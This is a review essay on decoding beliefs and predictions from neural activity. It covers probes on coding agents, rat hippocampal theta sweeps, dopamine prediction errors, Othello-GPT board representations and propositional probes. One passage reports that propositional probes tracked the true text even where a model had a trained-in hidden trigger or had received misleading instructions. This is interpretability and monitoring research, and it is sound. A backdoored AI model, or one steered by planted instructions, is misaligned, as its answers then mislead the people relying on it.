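In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask for accuracy, coherence, use, and uniformity, meaning that the same decoding works across subjects. They consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for their purpose, because a model that can mark claims as true or false can also mark one wrongly. They start with claims that the model should get right and leave systematically false beliefs for later. They also explain that accuracy alone is too weak, because on any usable set of claims,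 being true coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to check online. The rat's 90 successful trials have the same weakness, because the expectation and the food's location coincide in those trials.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion as a test of whether something is a representation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats it as a condition that any good theory of content must meet, not as a way to find out what a state represents. This disagreement is about definitions, and whichever side is right, looking at errors is still the most practical way to distinguish decoder A from decoder B.

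Chalmers also points out that the same content can be believed, wanted or merely supposed, and standard probes don't show which. An agent may represent "the tests pass" because it expects them to pass or because it is trying to make them pass. If the tests fail, the decoded goal would look just like a false expectation. The agent's next action can help distinguish the two, since an agent that expects success has a reason to stop and submit, while one that only wants it has a reason to keep working.

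### The coding-agent study

The most ambitious horizon curves for language-model agents so far are in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). The study collected 22,714 runs in which an agent tried to solve one of 1,231 software tasks, with up to ten attempts at each. The agents used either Qwen3.6-35B-A3B or Laguna-XS.2. Of the tasks, 500 came from SWE-Bench-Verified, which uses Python, and 731 came from the harder SWE-Bench-Pro, which includes several languages.

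The researchers saved the program after each of the agents' 79,480 edits and checked whether it could be parsed or compiled, whether it passed the whole test suite, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke anything that had worked before. They stored an activation at every fifth token the agents wrote, 22.4 million in all, and trained linear probes at five depths. No task appeared in both the training and test sets.

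The best probes for whether the current program passes all its tests had an AUC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.73 for Laguna, compared with 0.50 for probes with shuffled labels. Probes on the middle layers generally did best. Probes trained on one benchmark and evaluated on the other kept most of their AUC for predicting whether the program passes, reaching up to 0.78.

The score for whether the program parses is less convincing. It reached 0.78 for Laguna on SWE-Bench-Pro, but a probe on the first layer already scored 0.76, and scores on the other benchmark fell almost to chance. The first layer has done little processing, so these probes may have detected which programming language the agent was using and learned that programs in some languages fail to compile more often.

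Silva and colleagues trained a probe for each horizon up to 50 steps. With Laguna, the AUC for passing all tests began at about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60. They conclude that the agents represent programs up to roughly 25 steps before writing them, and they call this reach the latent programming horizon.

### How much of the horizon is foresight?

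The labels in this study change only when the agent edits the program. Each step has the label from the most recent edit, or the original program's label if the agent hasn't made an edit yet. The median run has two edits in 52 steps, so many of the future labels that the probes predict describe a program that hasn't changed since the prediction.

The formula for a slowly changing state gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. Laguna's median run on Verified has 55 steps and two edits. If the edits fell at random, a given stretch of 25 steps would contain neither about 30% of the time ((30/55)² ≈ 0.30). A probe that read only the present, with an AUC of 0.77, would then score about 0.58 at a horizon of 25 steps (0.5 + 0.30 × 0.27). The actual score was about 0.55, so persistence alone could explain it.

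On Pro, the median Laguna run has four edits in 56 steps, and the same calculation gives about 0.53, well below the 0.65 that the probes reached. The calculation probably understates persistence, because it treats whether the program fails after an edit as independent of whether it failed before, while many edits surely leave a failing program failing. Even so, something else is likely contributing to the probes' result.

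Task difficulty is the obvious candidate to explain the plateau at 0.60. It doesn't change during a run, so it would produce the same floor at every horizon. Keeping each task in only one of the two sets prevents a probe from memorising tasks, but the probe can still learn what hard tasks look like. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached an AUC of 0.84 on unseen Verified tasks using only facts known before the agent starts, and 0.79 using only the problem statement.

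Even the reading of the present may be simpler than it looks. The original program fails its tests, since repairing it is the task, so a probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit yet would already beat chance. If half of the failing moments came before the first edit, that probe would score 0.75. This could be a particular problem for the horizon curves, because Silva and colleagues dropped the last 50 steps of every run to keep the cases the same across horizons, so a run of 52 steps contributes only its first two. They repeated the analysis with a limit of 15 steps, which keeps at least 90% of runs, and the curves had the same shape, but persistence and difficulty would affect those curves too.

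Comparing runs of the same task can detect this, but shuffling labels can't, because it destroys the effects of persistence and difficulty along with any real foresight. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made such comparisons with the Verified runs from this study, in which Laguna had both successes and failures on 203 of the 500 tasks, and Qwen on 174. They trained linear probes on activations after one, three, five and ten turns to predict whether the run would succeed, then measured how well the probes ranked successes above failures of the same task. The early signal was weak, and other early-warning systems they tested, on several collections of runs, scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on such comparisons.

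The agents may still have some foresight. On the Laguna runs, the test could reliably detect only same-task scores above about 0.55, so it could have missed a small effect. In another collection of runs, predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour improved from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. The probes were also aimed at the run's final outcome, not the program's state a few steps later. The result therefore casts doubt mainly on the long plateau, and leaves open whether an agent at step 30 anticipates the result of an edit at step 35.

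A sharper control would compare two runs of the same task at the same step. In both runs, the program currently fails and the agent will make one edit within the next five steps, but only one run's edit fixes the program. Difficulty, present state and number of edits are therefore the same for both. If a probe could rank the run with the successful edit above the other well above chance, it would be detecting something specific to the run. Silva and colleagues have published their runs, with up to ten attempts per task, so other researchers could try this without collecting new data.

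Even a good result there wouldn't show whether the agents use the decoded information. Silva and colleagues didn't change any activations to test this, and they say their probes don't show it.

### Stronger designs

The easiest improvement is a better baseline. For a coding agent, this could include the task description, the current test results, the number of edits so far and the text the agent has just written. If the agent wrote "this won't work yet" two lines earlier, a probe that predicts failure reveals nothing that wasn't already in the text. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a representation adds by comparing a probe given both the baseline and the representation with one given only the baseline.

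Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made a similar comparison for 6,727 agent runs, using visible behaviour instead of activations. A predictor given only the model's failure rate on its other attempts at the same task scored 0.894. One given only features of the current run scored 0.726, and one given both scored 0.923. Adding the run's features to the failure rate therefore raised the score by only about 0.03, far less than one would expect from the 0.726 they scored alone.

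Researchers can also use labels that depend less on luck than a single outcome does, since a sound expectation may fail and a poor one may succeed. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, studied language-model agents in simulated households and science laboratories. They let the agent continue many times from each step and scored the step by how those continuations turned out. One agent, whose task was to put a roll of paper next to a toilet, searched sensibly at first and then tried to use a drawer that didn't exist. Labelling the whole run "failed" would have hidden the good start. Step-by-step labels measure the agent's real prospects, which are the right standard for calibration, but the agent may be more or less optimistic than those prospects justify.

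Researchers can get stronger evidence that a probe decodes a prediction, and not just the present state, by announcing a change to the environment before it happens. Suppose an agent learns that a server will shut down in five steps. As soon as the agent has taken in the warning, a probe for five steps ahead should read "down", while a probe for the present should still read "running". If both keep reading "running", the five-step probe was only decoding the present state.

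Experimenters can create the false expectations that the error test needs by changing something after the reading without telling the agent. Suppose a script moves a file that the agent is about to open, and the new location appears in the middle of a long listing, where the agent may overlook it. A decoder that makes its own forecast from what the agent has observed could switch to the new location as soon as the listing arrives, while a decoder of the agent's expectation should switch only when the agent stops acting as if the file were in the old place. The experimenters should choose at random which runs to change, so that the change is unrelated to task difficulty or to how well the agent is doing.

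The agent's reaction when an expectation fails is a further check. A rat that finds an empty food cup may search around it, and a coding agent may rerun a test that it expected to pass. For language models there is also a direct measure of surprise, because the network gives a probability to each possible next token, including the tokens of a tool's output:

surprise = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(what the agent observed).

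If the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.9 and "failed" 0.1, then "passed" carries 0.15 bits of surprise and "failed" 3.3 bits.

Some messages are surprising because they are rare, so a fair comparison uses the agent's reactions to the same message after different probe readings. A test failure should cause more surprise and more rechecking after a reading of "will pass" than after a reading of "will fail". If the agent reacts the same way in both cases, the probe may have correctly predicted the test result without reading what the agent expected.

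## What predictions have been read from animal brains?

Most of the evidence comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that mammals need for memory and navigation. Each of its place cells fires when a rat is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field, so a recording from a few dozen of them shows roughly where the rat is. But several times a second, cells fire for places the rat hasn't reached yet. Neuroscientists have disagreed for almost twenty years about whether this activity is part of how a rat decides where to go.

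### From spikes to places

To decode a rat's position, researchers first let it run through a maze and measure each cell's average firing rate at every place. They then take a short window of the recording, count each cell's spikes, and work out which place is most likely to have produced those counts. The usual method is Bayes' rule:

*P*(place | counts) ∝ *P*(place) × ∏<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*n<sub>i</sub>* | place).

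*P*(place) is the prior, the probability of each place before looking at any spikes, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the spike count of cell *i*. For each cell, researchers usually use the Poisson formula, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate:

*P*(*n* | place) = μ<sup>*n*</sup> *e*<sup>−μ</sup> / *n*!, where μ = firing rate at that place × length of the window.

Suppose cell A fires at 20 spikes per second on the left arm of a maze and 2 on the right, and cell B does the opposite. In a window of 0.1 seconds, we expect 2 spikes from A and 0.2 from B if the place is left, and the reverse if it is right. We count 2 from A and 0 from B. The probability of these counts is 2*e*<sup>−2.2</sup> ≈ 0.22 for left and 0.02*e*<sup>−2.2</sup> ≈ 0.0022 for right. If both arms were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 100 to 1 for left.

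This decoder can only output "left" or "right", because those are the only places it includes. If the activity represented the rat's home cage, or a point beyond the maze wall, the decoder would still output one of the arms, perhaps with high confidence.

The odds also depend on the assumption that the cells fire independently once the animal's location is fixed, because the decoder multiplies their probabilities. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) explains that this assumption makes the calculation possible with a realistic amount of data, but that researchers dispute whether it is true. If two cells tend to fire together for a reason other than location, the decoder counts the same evidence twice.

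The length of the time window also affects the reading. In work Johnson cites, readings from windows of about a second best matched the rat's true position. Shorter windows give readings that differ from it, and researchers used to treat the difference as error. But a rat that remembers or imagines another place should also produce a reading that differs from its position, so comparing the two can't establish whether the reading is correct. Johnson suggests checking whether the cells agree with one another. If the cells for the far end of the left arm all fire together while the rest stay quiet, the activity probably represents that place even though the rat is somewhere else, but this doesn't show that the rat expects to go there.

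### Sweeps ahead of the animal

While a rat is moving, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. As Drieu and Zugaro (2019) explain in *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, a place cell fires late in the theta cycle when the rat enters the cell's field, and earlier in each following cycle as the rat crosses it. Because the rat is always leaving some fields while entering others, the cells fire within each cycle in the order their fields lie along the path, starting with those just behind the rat. This order of firing is called a theta sequence. When researchers decode position from it in very short time windows, the decoded position sweeps from behind the rat to some way ahead of it in about a tenth of a second.

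Whether a sweep is a prediction depends partly on what causes the late spikes. Parra-Barrero and Cheng (2023), in *Learning to predict future locations with internally generated theta sequences*, point out that in some models every spike is tied to input from outside the hippocampus. A late spike then reflects what the rat is sensing at the edge of the field, and the decoded place is ahead of the rat only because we label the cell by the middle of its field. In other models, activity spreads through connections from cells for the present place to cells for the next one, so the network itself generates the upcoming places.

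Parra-Barrero and Cheng simulated a network of the second kind. Its sweeps could only start at the animal's current position, but the decoded sweeps started behind it because the measured place fields included spikes fired in advance, which shifted both the fields and the decoded positions backwards. The same artifact may account for some of the past positions decoded from real theta sequences. In earlier work on rats, Parra-Barrero and Cheng found that a sweep reaches roughly where the animal would be after a fixed time at its usual speed for that part of the track, even if it is running faster or slower than usual, so the sweep seems to reflect the animal's usual behavior there more than its behavior on the current run.

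### Do the sweeps match the choice?

A straight track has only one way forward, so researchers turned to mazes with forks. Johnson describes experiments on two such mazes, published with David Redish in 2007. The first had four T-shaped junctions in a row, and the correct sequence of turns changed each day. Six rats ran it in 21 sessions. The second had a single junction, where a low tone meant food was on the left and a high tone meant it was on the right. Two rats learned this task over 15 sessions.

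When a rat paused at a difficult junction and looked back and forth, the position decoded from its brain activity moved ahead of it, first down one arm and then down the other. A single one of these sweeps therefore didn't identify the arm the rat would take. The sweeps were also specific to the task and changed with experience, as we would expect if they helped the rat decide.

Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, did find a match with later behaviour. Their rats chose which feeding sites to run to. Sweeps extended farther ahead when the rat was running to a distant goal than to a near one, and their length predicted the destination. When the rats arrived, the sweeps were similar wherever the journey had begun, so their length depended on what lay ahead, not on how far the rat had come.

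In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,756 cells from 12 rats in a maze with a central stem and two outer arms. To get food, a rat coming out of the stem had to take the arm it hadn't visited last time. As the rats approached the fork, often at a run, the position decoded from the cells' activity could switch between the left and right arms on every theta cycle, about eight times a second. It switched this way for at least four cycles in a row in 141 periods. In 93 of those periods, the alternation was stronger than in shuffled data at the 5% threshold, which about seven would pass by chance.

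The decoded arm didn't reliably predict which way the rat went. This is compatible with the rat weighing both options, but also with a fixed rhythm unrelated to the choice. The researchers also found activity representing the opposite running direction, as if the rat might turn round. Kay told Nautilus, in *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures*, that this is evidence against the idea that the hippocampus simply predicts what the animal will encounter next.

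Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021), in *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used a similar maze and recorded simultaneously from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions. Nine rats learned the task in eight sessions on a single day, and by the end they chose the correct outer arm 80.8% of the time. Before the fork, theta sequences in the hippocampus represented the chosen and rejected arms equally, while those in the prefrontal cortex predicted the coming choice well above chance.

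The prefrontal sequences predicted the arm the rat chose about as well on incorrect trials as on correct ones, so they tracked the rat's choice rather than the food's actual location. But they may represent where the rat intends to go, not where it expects food.

When Tang and colleagues decoded hippocampal activity in longer windows of 120 milliseconds, about one theta cycle, it did predict the rat's choice while the rat was still on the stem. This activity may represent the route more than the goal. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* (2016) analysed 25 groups of cells from six rats in a maze with four routes, two of which led to the same place. Firing on the stem predicted the destination above chance, but the patterns differed between the two routes to the shared goal. A decoder trained on destinations would have worked well but given a misleading idea of what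 the cells distinguish.

### Alternation where there is no choice

The most serious challenge to the planning view comes from the medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Vollan and colleagues (2025) found that it has its own theta sweeps, which point ahead and alternate between left and right from one cycle to the next. These sweeps appear in rats foraging in the open, where there is no fork, and even during REM sleep. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, tested whether such a rhythm could explain the apparent planning.

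A simulated rat ran through a T-shaped maze. For the first half of each theta cycle, an internal point stayed at the rat's position. For the second half, it moved forward at 8 metres per second, 20° to the left or right of the rat's heading, switching sides every cycle. The simulated place cells fired according to their straight-line distance from this point, regardless of the walls. The simulation did not represent a choice or the shape of the maze ahead.

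With ten cycles a second, the point moves for 0.05 seconds and travels 40 centimetres, ending about 38 centimetres ahead of the rat and 14 to the side. If the rat is 20 centimetres from the junction, that endpoint is outside the maze. But the decoder includes only places the rat has visited, so it returns the best match on the track, in either the left or the right arm. The decoded position then appears to run up the stem and turn into the two arms alternately, much as in the recordings from real rats. Much of what looks like planning here comes from the decoder's limited set of answers.

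Nakano and colleagues then reanalysed recordings of 287 cells in the hippocampus and 681 in and next to the medial entorhinal cortex of one of Vollan's rats. At the fork, the hippocampal sweeps alternated between left and right, as Kay and colleagues had found. Entorhinal cells that preferred a direction fired before the hippocampal cells for places in that direction, by an average of about 39 milliseconds in one group and 29 in the other.

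The same alternation appeared when the rat was returning from an outer arm, where the rule is always to enter the stem, and at the maze's outer corners, where the track leads only one way. As the rat approached one corner, its place cells alternated between representing the track round the bend and the corner itself. A rat has nothing to decide at such a corner, so alternation alone doesn't show that it is deliberating.

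The sweeps could still follow the track instead of cutting across it. To test this, Nakano and colleagues checked where on the stem the cells for the outer arms were most active. Sweeps that cut straight ahead should overshoot the arms once the rat gets close, so activity should peak before the fork. Activity did peak before the fork in the recording, but the evidence is weak. The analysis used 21 cells, the difference only just passed the significance test, and the researchers chose the position to compare with the fork because activity was highest there, which makes a difference easier to find.

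### What the planning view can still explain

The reanalysis's biggest limitation is that it used a single rat. It also concerns where the alternation comes from, and a signal that starts as a fixed rhythm could still be useful. The prefrontal cortex might use the leftward and rightward sweeps to compare the two arms at a fork, but ignore the sweeps at a corner. Tang and colleagues found some coordination of this kind. When the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex produced sequences in the same theta cycle, the prefrontal sequence tended to match the hippocampal one if that represented the chosen arm, but not if it represented the other arm.

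Kay and colleagues also point out that individual cells were more likely to skip every other theta cycle when the rat was running towards the fork than when it was coming back down the same stem. An approaching choice may strengthen the alternation, but the shape of the maze could also explain the difference. On the way back there are no side arms ahead, so sweeps to the left and right would both activate the cells for the stem.

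Findings that don't depend on left-right alternation are harder for the entorhinal account to explain. Wikenheiser and Redish found that sweeps were longer on the way to distant goals, which the account doesn't predict. Nakano and colleagues cite work in which theta activity changed with the rewards on offer and sometimes represented distant parts of a maze. *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations* reports that theta sequences in animals standing still favoured remote places and especially the next choice. Vollan and colleagues later found that the entorhinal sweeps can turn towards food, so the sweeps may not be completely fixed either.

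Theta sequences can represent smells as well as places. Shahbaba, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal ensembles represent sequential relationships among an extended sequence of nonspatial events*, taught rats a series of five smells, presented several seconds apart at the same port. The rats had to judge whether each smell came in the right order. Hippocampal activity during one smell also represented its neighbours in the series, in order, and could do so within a single theta cycle. Sweeps to the left and right of a rat's head can't easily explain this ordering of smells.

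However, the rat may decide where to go in these mazes before it reaches the stem. While it rests at the food well, its hippocampus produces fast sequences called replay when the theta rhythm is absent. Tang and colleagues used joint replay in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex to predict whether the next run would be correct, whereas theta sequences during correct and incorrect runs were similar. Nakano and colleagues also cite two experiments that disturbed the medial septum, a region that helps pace theta. Disturbing it on the way to the fork didn't affect performance, but disturbing it at other points in the task did. If the rat has already decided, sweeps on the stem may keep the options available or help it remember the run, without determining where it goes.

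Nakano and colleagues propose an F-shaped maze to test whether the sweeps follow a fixed left-right rhythm or depend on the options in the task. It has the same stem and two arms, but both arms are on the right. If the rhythm is fixed, the sweeps would still go left and right, so the decoded position shouldn't alternate between the arms. If it does alternate between them, the sweeps must depend on the options, and recordings from several brain regions could show where that influence comes from.

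If the alternation between the arms disappears, the next step is to compare the rats' performance with their performance in a T-shaped maze. If they do equally well, they probably didn't need the left-right sweeps. Worse performance could mean that they had been using the sweeps to plan, even though the sweeps came from a fixed rhythm, but it could also mean that two arms on the same side are easier to confuse. Interrupting the sweeps only at the fork would test more directly whether the rats use them.

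Robinson and Brandon (2021) propose in *Skipping ahead* that a circuit linking the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus through the nucleus reuniens, a small region in the middle of the brain, keeps alternative futures in separate theta cycles. In earlier experiments, silencing the nucleus reuniens abolished the activity on the stem that predicted the rat's next turn. A similar experiment could test whether silencing it also stops the alternation between arms, and whether the rats then make worse choices.

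### Dopamine and surprise

Researchers can also read an expectation from the brain's reaction when something better or worse than expected happens. The best-known example comes from dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that release dopamine across large parts of the brain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first, the cells fired a brief burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the cells fired the burst at this cue instead and responded little to the juice. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due.

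In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

Here *V*(*s*) is the total future reward the animal expects in its present state, *r* is the reward it receives on moving to the next state *s*′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a drop of juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the formula gives:

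| Event | *r* | *V*(*s*) | *V*(*s*′) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cue, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Juice, after learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, firing drops when nothing is happening in the outside world, so the drop must come from something inside the monkey that represents both the juice and roughly when it was due. The size of the response also depends on how likely the juice is. If a cue is followed by juice with probability *p*, then δ should be *p* at the cue and 1 − *p* when the juice comes. In a later experiment with several probabilities, Schultz and colleagues found that as *p* increased, the response to the cue grew and the response to the juice shrank.

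A dopamine response to a cue could still reflect how often the cue and the juice had occurred together, without any expectation. Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz (2001) separated the two possibilities. Monkeys first learned that one picture meant juice and another meant none. The researchers then added a new picture to each, and juice followed both pairs. Both new pictures were therefore paired with juice in the same way, but only one came with juice that the monkey didn't already expect. When the researchers later showed the new pictures alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation mainly for that one, and their dopamine neurons also responded mainly to it. The dopamine signal therefore followed what the monkeys had learned to expect.

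This kind of reading contains much less detail than a decoded position. The error is a single number for how much better or worse things turned out than expected, so it doesn't reveal which reward the animal expected or where. For example, a cue that guarantees a small drop of juice should produce the same response as a cue that signals a 50% chance of a drop worth twice as much.

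## Can the present state of the environment be read from a neural network?

In small environments with known rules, researchers can read the present state from a network's activity, often very accurately. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. This setup avoids two difficulties of the rat experiments, because a program can compute the true position after every move and researchers can record all of the network's activity instead of a few dozen cells.

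The idea came from work on chess, in which Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on written moves in 2021. The model predicted legal moves so accurately that it seemed to be tracking the board, but they didn't look for the board in its activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed language models for simple facts about the situations described in a text, such as the amount and colour of the liquid in a beaker. The evidence was suggestive but fairly weak.

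### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token for the square played, and the network received no picture of the board and no rules. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every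 game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with 27% to 29% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear form.

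In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls being unimpressed by this result, because a non-linear probe might work out the board itself from a compressed list of moves. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which also preserves some information about the moves, and this partly answers her objection. But training could have made the list of moves easier to use without producing a representation of the board.

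### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) settled most of this doubt by changing the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the same network to identify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the current player's colour. Accuracy rose to 99.6%, from 75.0% when the labels were black and white.

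A little arithmetic explains the difference. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

colour = *m* × *p*.

If the activations contain *m* and *p* as separate directions, a linear probe can read either one, but it can't multiply them to get the colour. Over a whole game, "mine" means black about half the time, so *m* alone gives almost no information about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, which is close to what the black-and-white probes achieved.

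The new labels add no information about the board, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between them and the old ones. They also suit the game, because the rules are the same for both players and a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that take information only from the current player's earlier moves, or only from the opponent's.

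A probe therefore tests a guess about which variables the network uses, as well as whether the information is there. The linear probe failed largely because the squares were labelled black and white, which had seemed the obvious choice, but the failure looked like a fact about the network. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Researchers could quickly try the alternative in Othello, but nobody has a short list of alternatives for most of what a language model represents.

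### Changing the board

If the network uses the decoded board, changing one square should change which moves the network treats as legal. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations, from a middle layer upwards, until the probe decoded a different colour for a chosen square. They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

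In a repeat of the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have seen such boards in training, so it must have some general way of getting from a board to its legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer to push a square towards "mine" or "yours". This left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Such a simple edit leaves little room for the probe to add computation of its own, so the result is good evidence that these directions represent "mine" and "yours".

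However, the network also has a way to find legal moves without using the board. From about the middle of the game, it increasingly often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few empty squares are left, most of them may be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network appears to use both methods. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. A network can therefore use a decoded board without relying on it for every move.

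### Larger language models

Othello-GPT is tiny by current standards. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about seven billion adjustable numbers. When trained on all of the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

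Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's, instead of probing for the board. The average similarity after alignment was between 69% and 97%, depending on the pair of models, the games and the method. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models learned to represent the board.

That seems too strong. The comparison doesn't test either model against the true board, and two models that stored only the list of moves might also align well. The aligned models had also trained on just 20,000 games, at which point the models trained on random games still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The study does show that very different models can learn to play legally and develop similar activations, but the main evidence for a readable board still comes from the probes and interventions.

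Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) studied planning instead of board games. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, they further trained versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B on plans for two standard puzzles. In Blocksworld, an arm stacks blocks on a table one at a time, and in Logistics, aeroplanes carry packages between cities. The models received the starting state and the goal, followed by a list of actions, and most learned to produce valid plans almost every time.

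The researchers stopped each plan at a random step, added every possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. Probes that predicted whether the added action was valid reached an F1 score close to 1.0 by the middle layers. F1 is useful here because often more than 90% of the actions were invalid, and a probe scores high only if it finds most of the valid actions and labels few invalid ones as valid.

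Probes for facts about the state varied much more in accuracy. In Blocksworld, the probe for "the arm is empty" was almost perfect, while the one for "this block is on that block" did poorly. Emami and colleagues describe this as partial recovery of the world model, but suggest that part of the gap comes from the labels, few of which are positive because one particular block is rarely on another. Another possible explanation, suggested by the Othello results, is that the model keeps this information in a different form or at other positions in the text. It must have some of the information, because taking one block off another is valid only if the first is on the second, and the model recognises valid actions very well.

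The models' output probabilities often distinguished valid from invalid actions less well than the probes did. In Blocksworld, a model trained on random valid actions ranked all the valid next actions above all the invalid ones in 80% of test plans. A model trained on the shortest plans did so in only 9%, even though its activations separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly. This is probably because the shortest plans contain only useful actions, so the model learned to give almost no probability to actions that were valid but useless.

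Emami and colleagues didn't change the activations, so their probes don't show that the models use this information when they plan. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because on puzzles with more blocks than in training, the probes for valid actions still worked well, but the model trained on simple random walks never reached the goal.

### Putting facts together from words

Researchers can train a probe for each square of an Othello board, but ordinary text has no fixed list of things to probe for, because it introduces people and objects as it goes along. A decoder must also recover which properties belong to which person or object. Finding "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist" in the activations doesn't show which of the two people is the nurse.

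Feng and colleagues (2024) decode statements about the world from a language model's activations in two steps in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. First, probes identify names and properties at individual words. A decoder then compares the activations for these words in a "binding subspace", a small set of directions in which words that belong together have similar activations. For the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the activation for "nurse" is close to the one for "Greg" in this subspace and far from the one for "Laura". The decoder therefore returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

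Because the parts can recombine, a decoder that can recognise 100 names and 50 jobs can produce 5,000 statements without a separate probe for each. Feng and colleagues trained theirs on simple template sentences, and it still worked when they rewrote the text as short stories or translated it into Spanish. Its output also matched the text in three situations where the model's answers didn't: when the input contained misleading instructions, when someone had trained a hidden trigger into the model, and when gender stereotypes affected the answer.

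The method can only return statements built from the kinds of facts that the researchers included. The binding directions may also shift. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) found that the subspace it used for binding changes position between contexts, but in a consistent pattern, so a decoder might be able to correct for the shifts.

The current state is harder to read when a text describes changes to it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used stories in which objects move between seven boxes. Probes on the final word in Llama 3.1 70B couldn't consistently recover the contents of all the boxes. The model may store information about each box at the words that mention it and combine it only when a question requires it. In Othello-GPT, the whole board can be read from the activity at a single token, perhaps because every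 prediction depends on most of the board.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The full list of moves determines the Othello board, but most agents are uncertain about the state of their environment. An agent in a partly hidden environment may need a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the environment could be in. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines the term more generally, as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. A complete copy of the past also fits this definition, so the interesting belief states are the compact ones.

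Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between hidden states and give out a token at each step. An observer who knows the process can update a belief after each token *x* with Bayes' rule:

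new belief in *s*′ ∝ Σ<sub>*s*</sub> (old belief in *s*) × Pr(*x*, *s*′ | *s*).

For each state *s*′, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the ways the process could have produced *x* and ended in *s*′, then rescales these totals so that they sum to 1.

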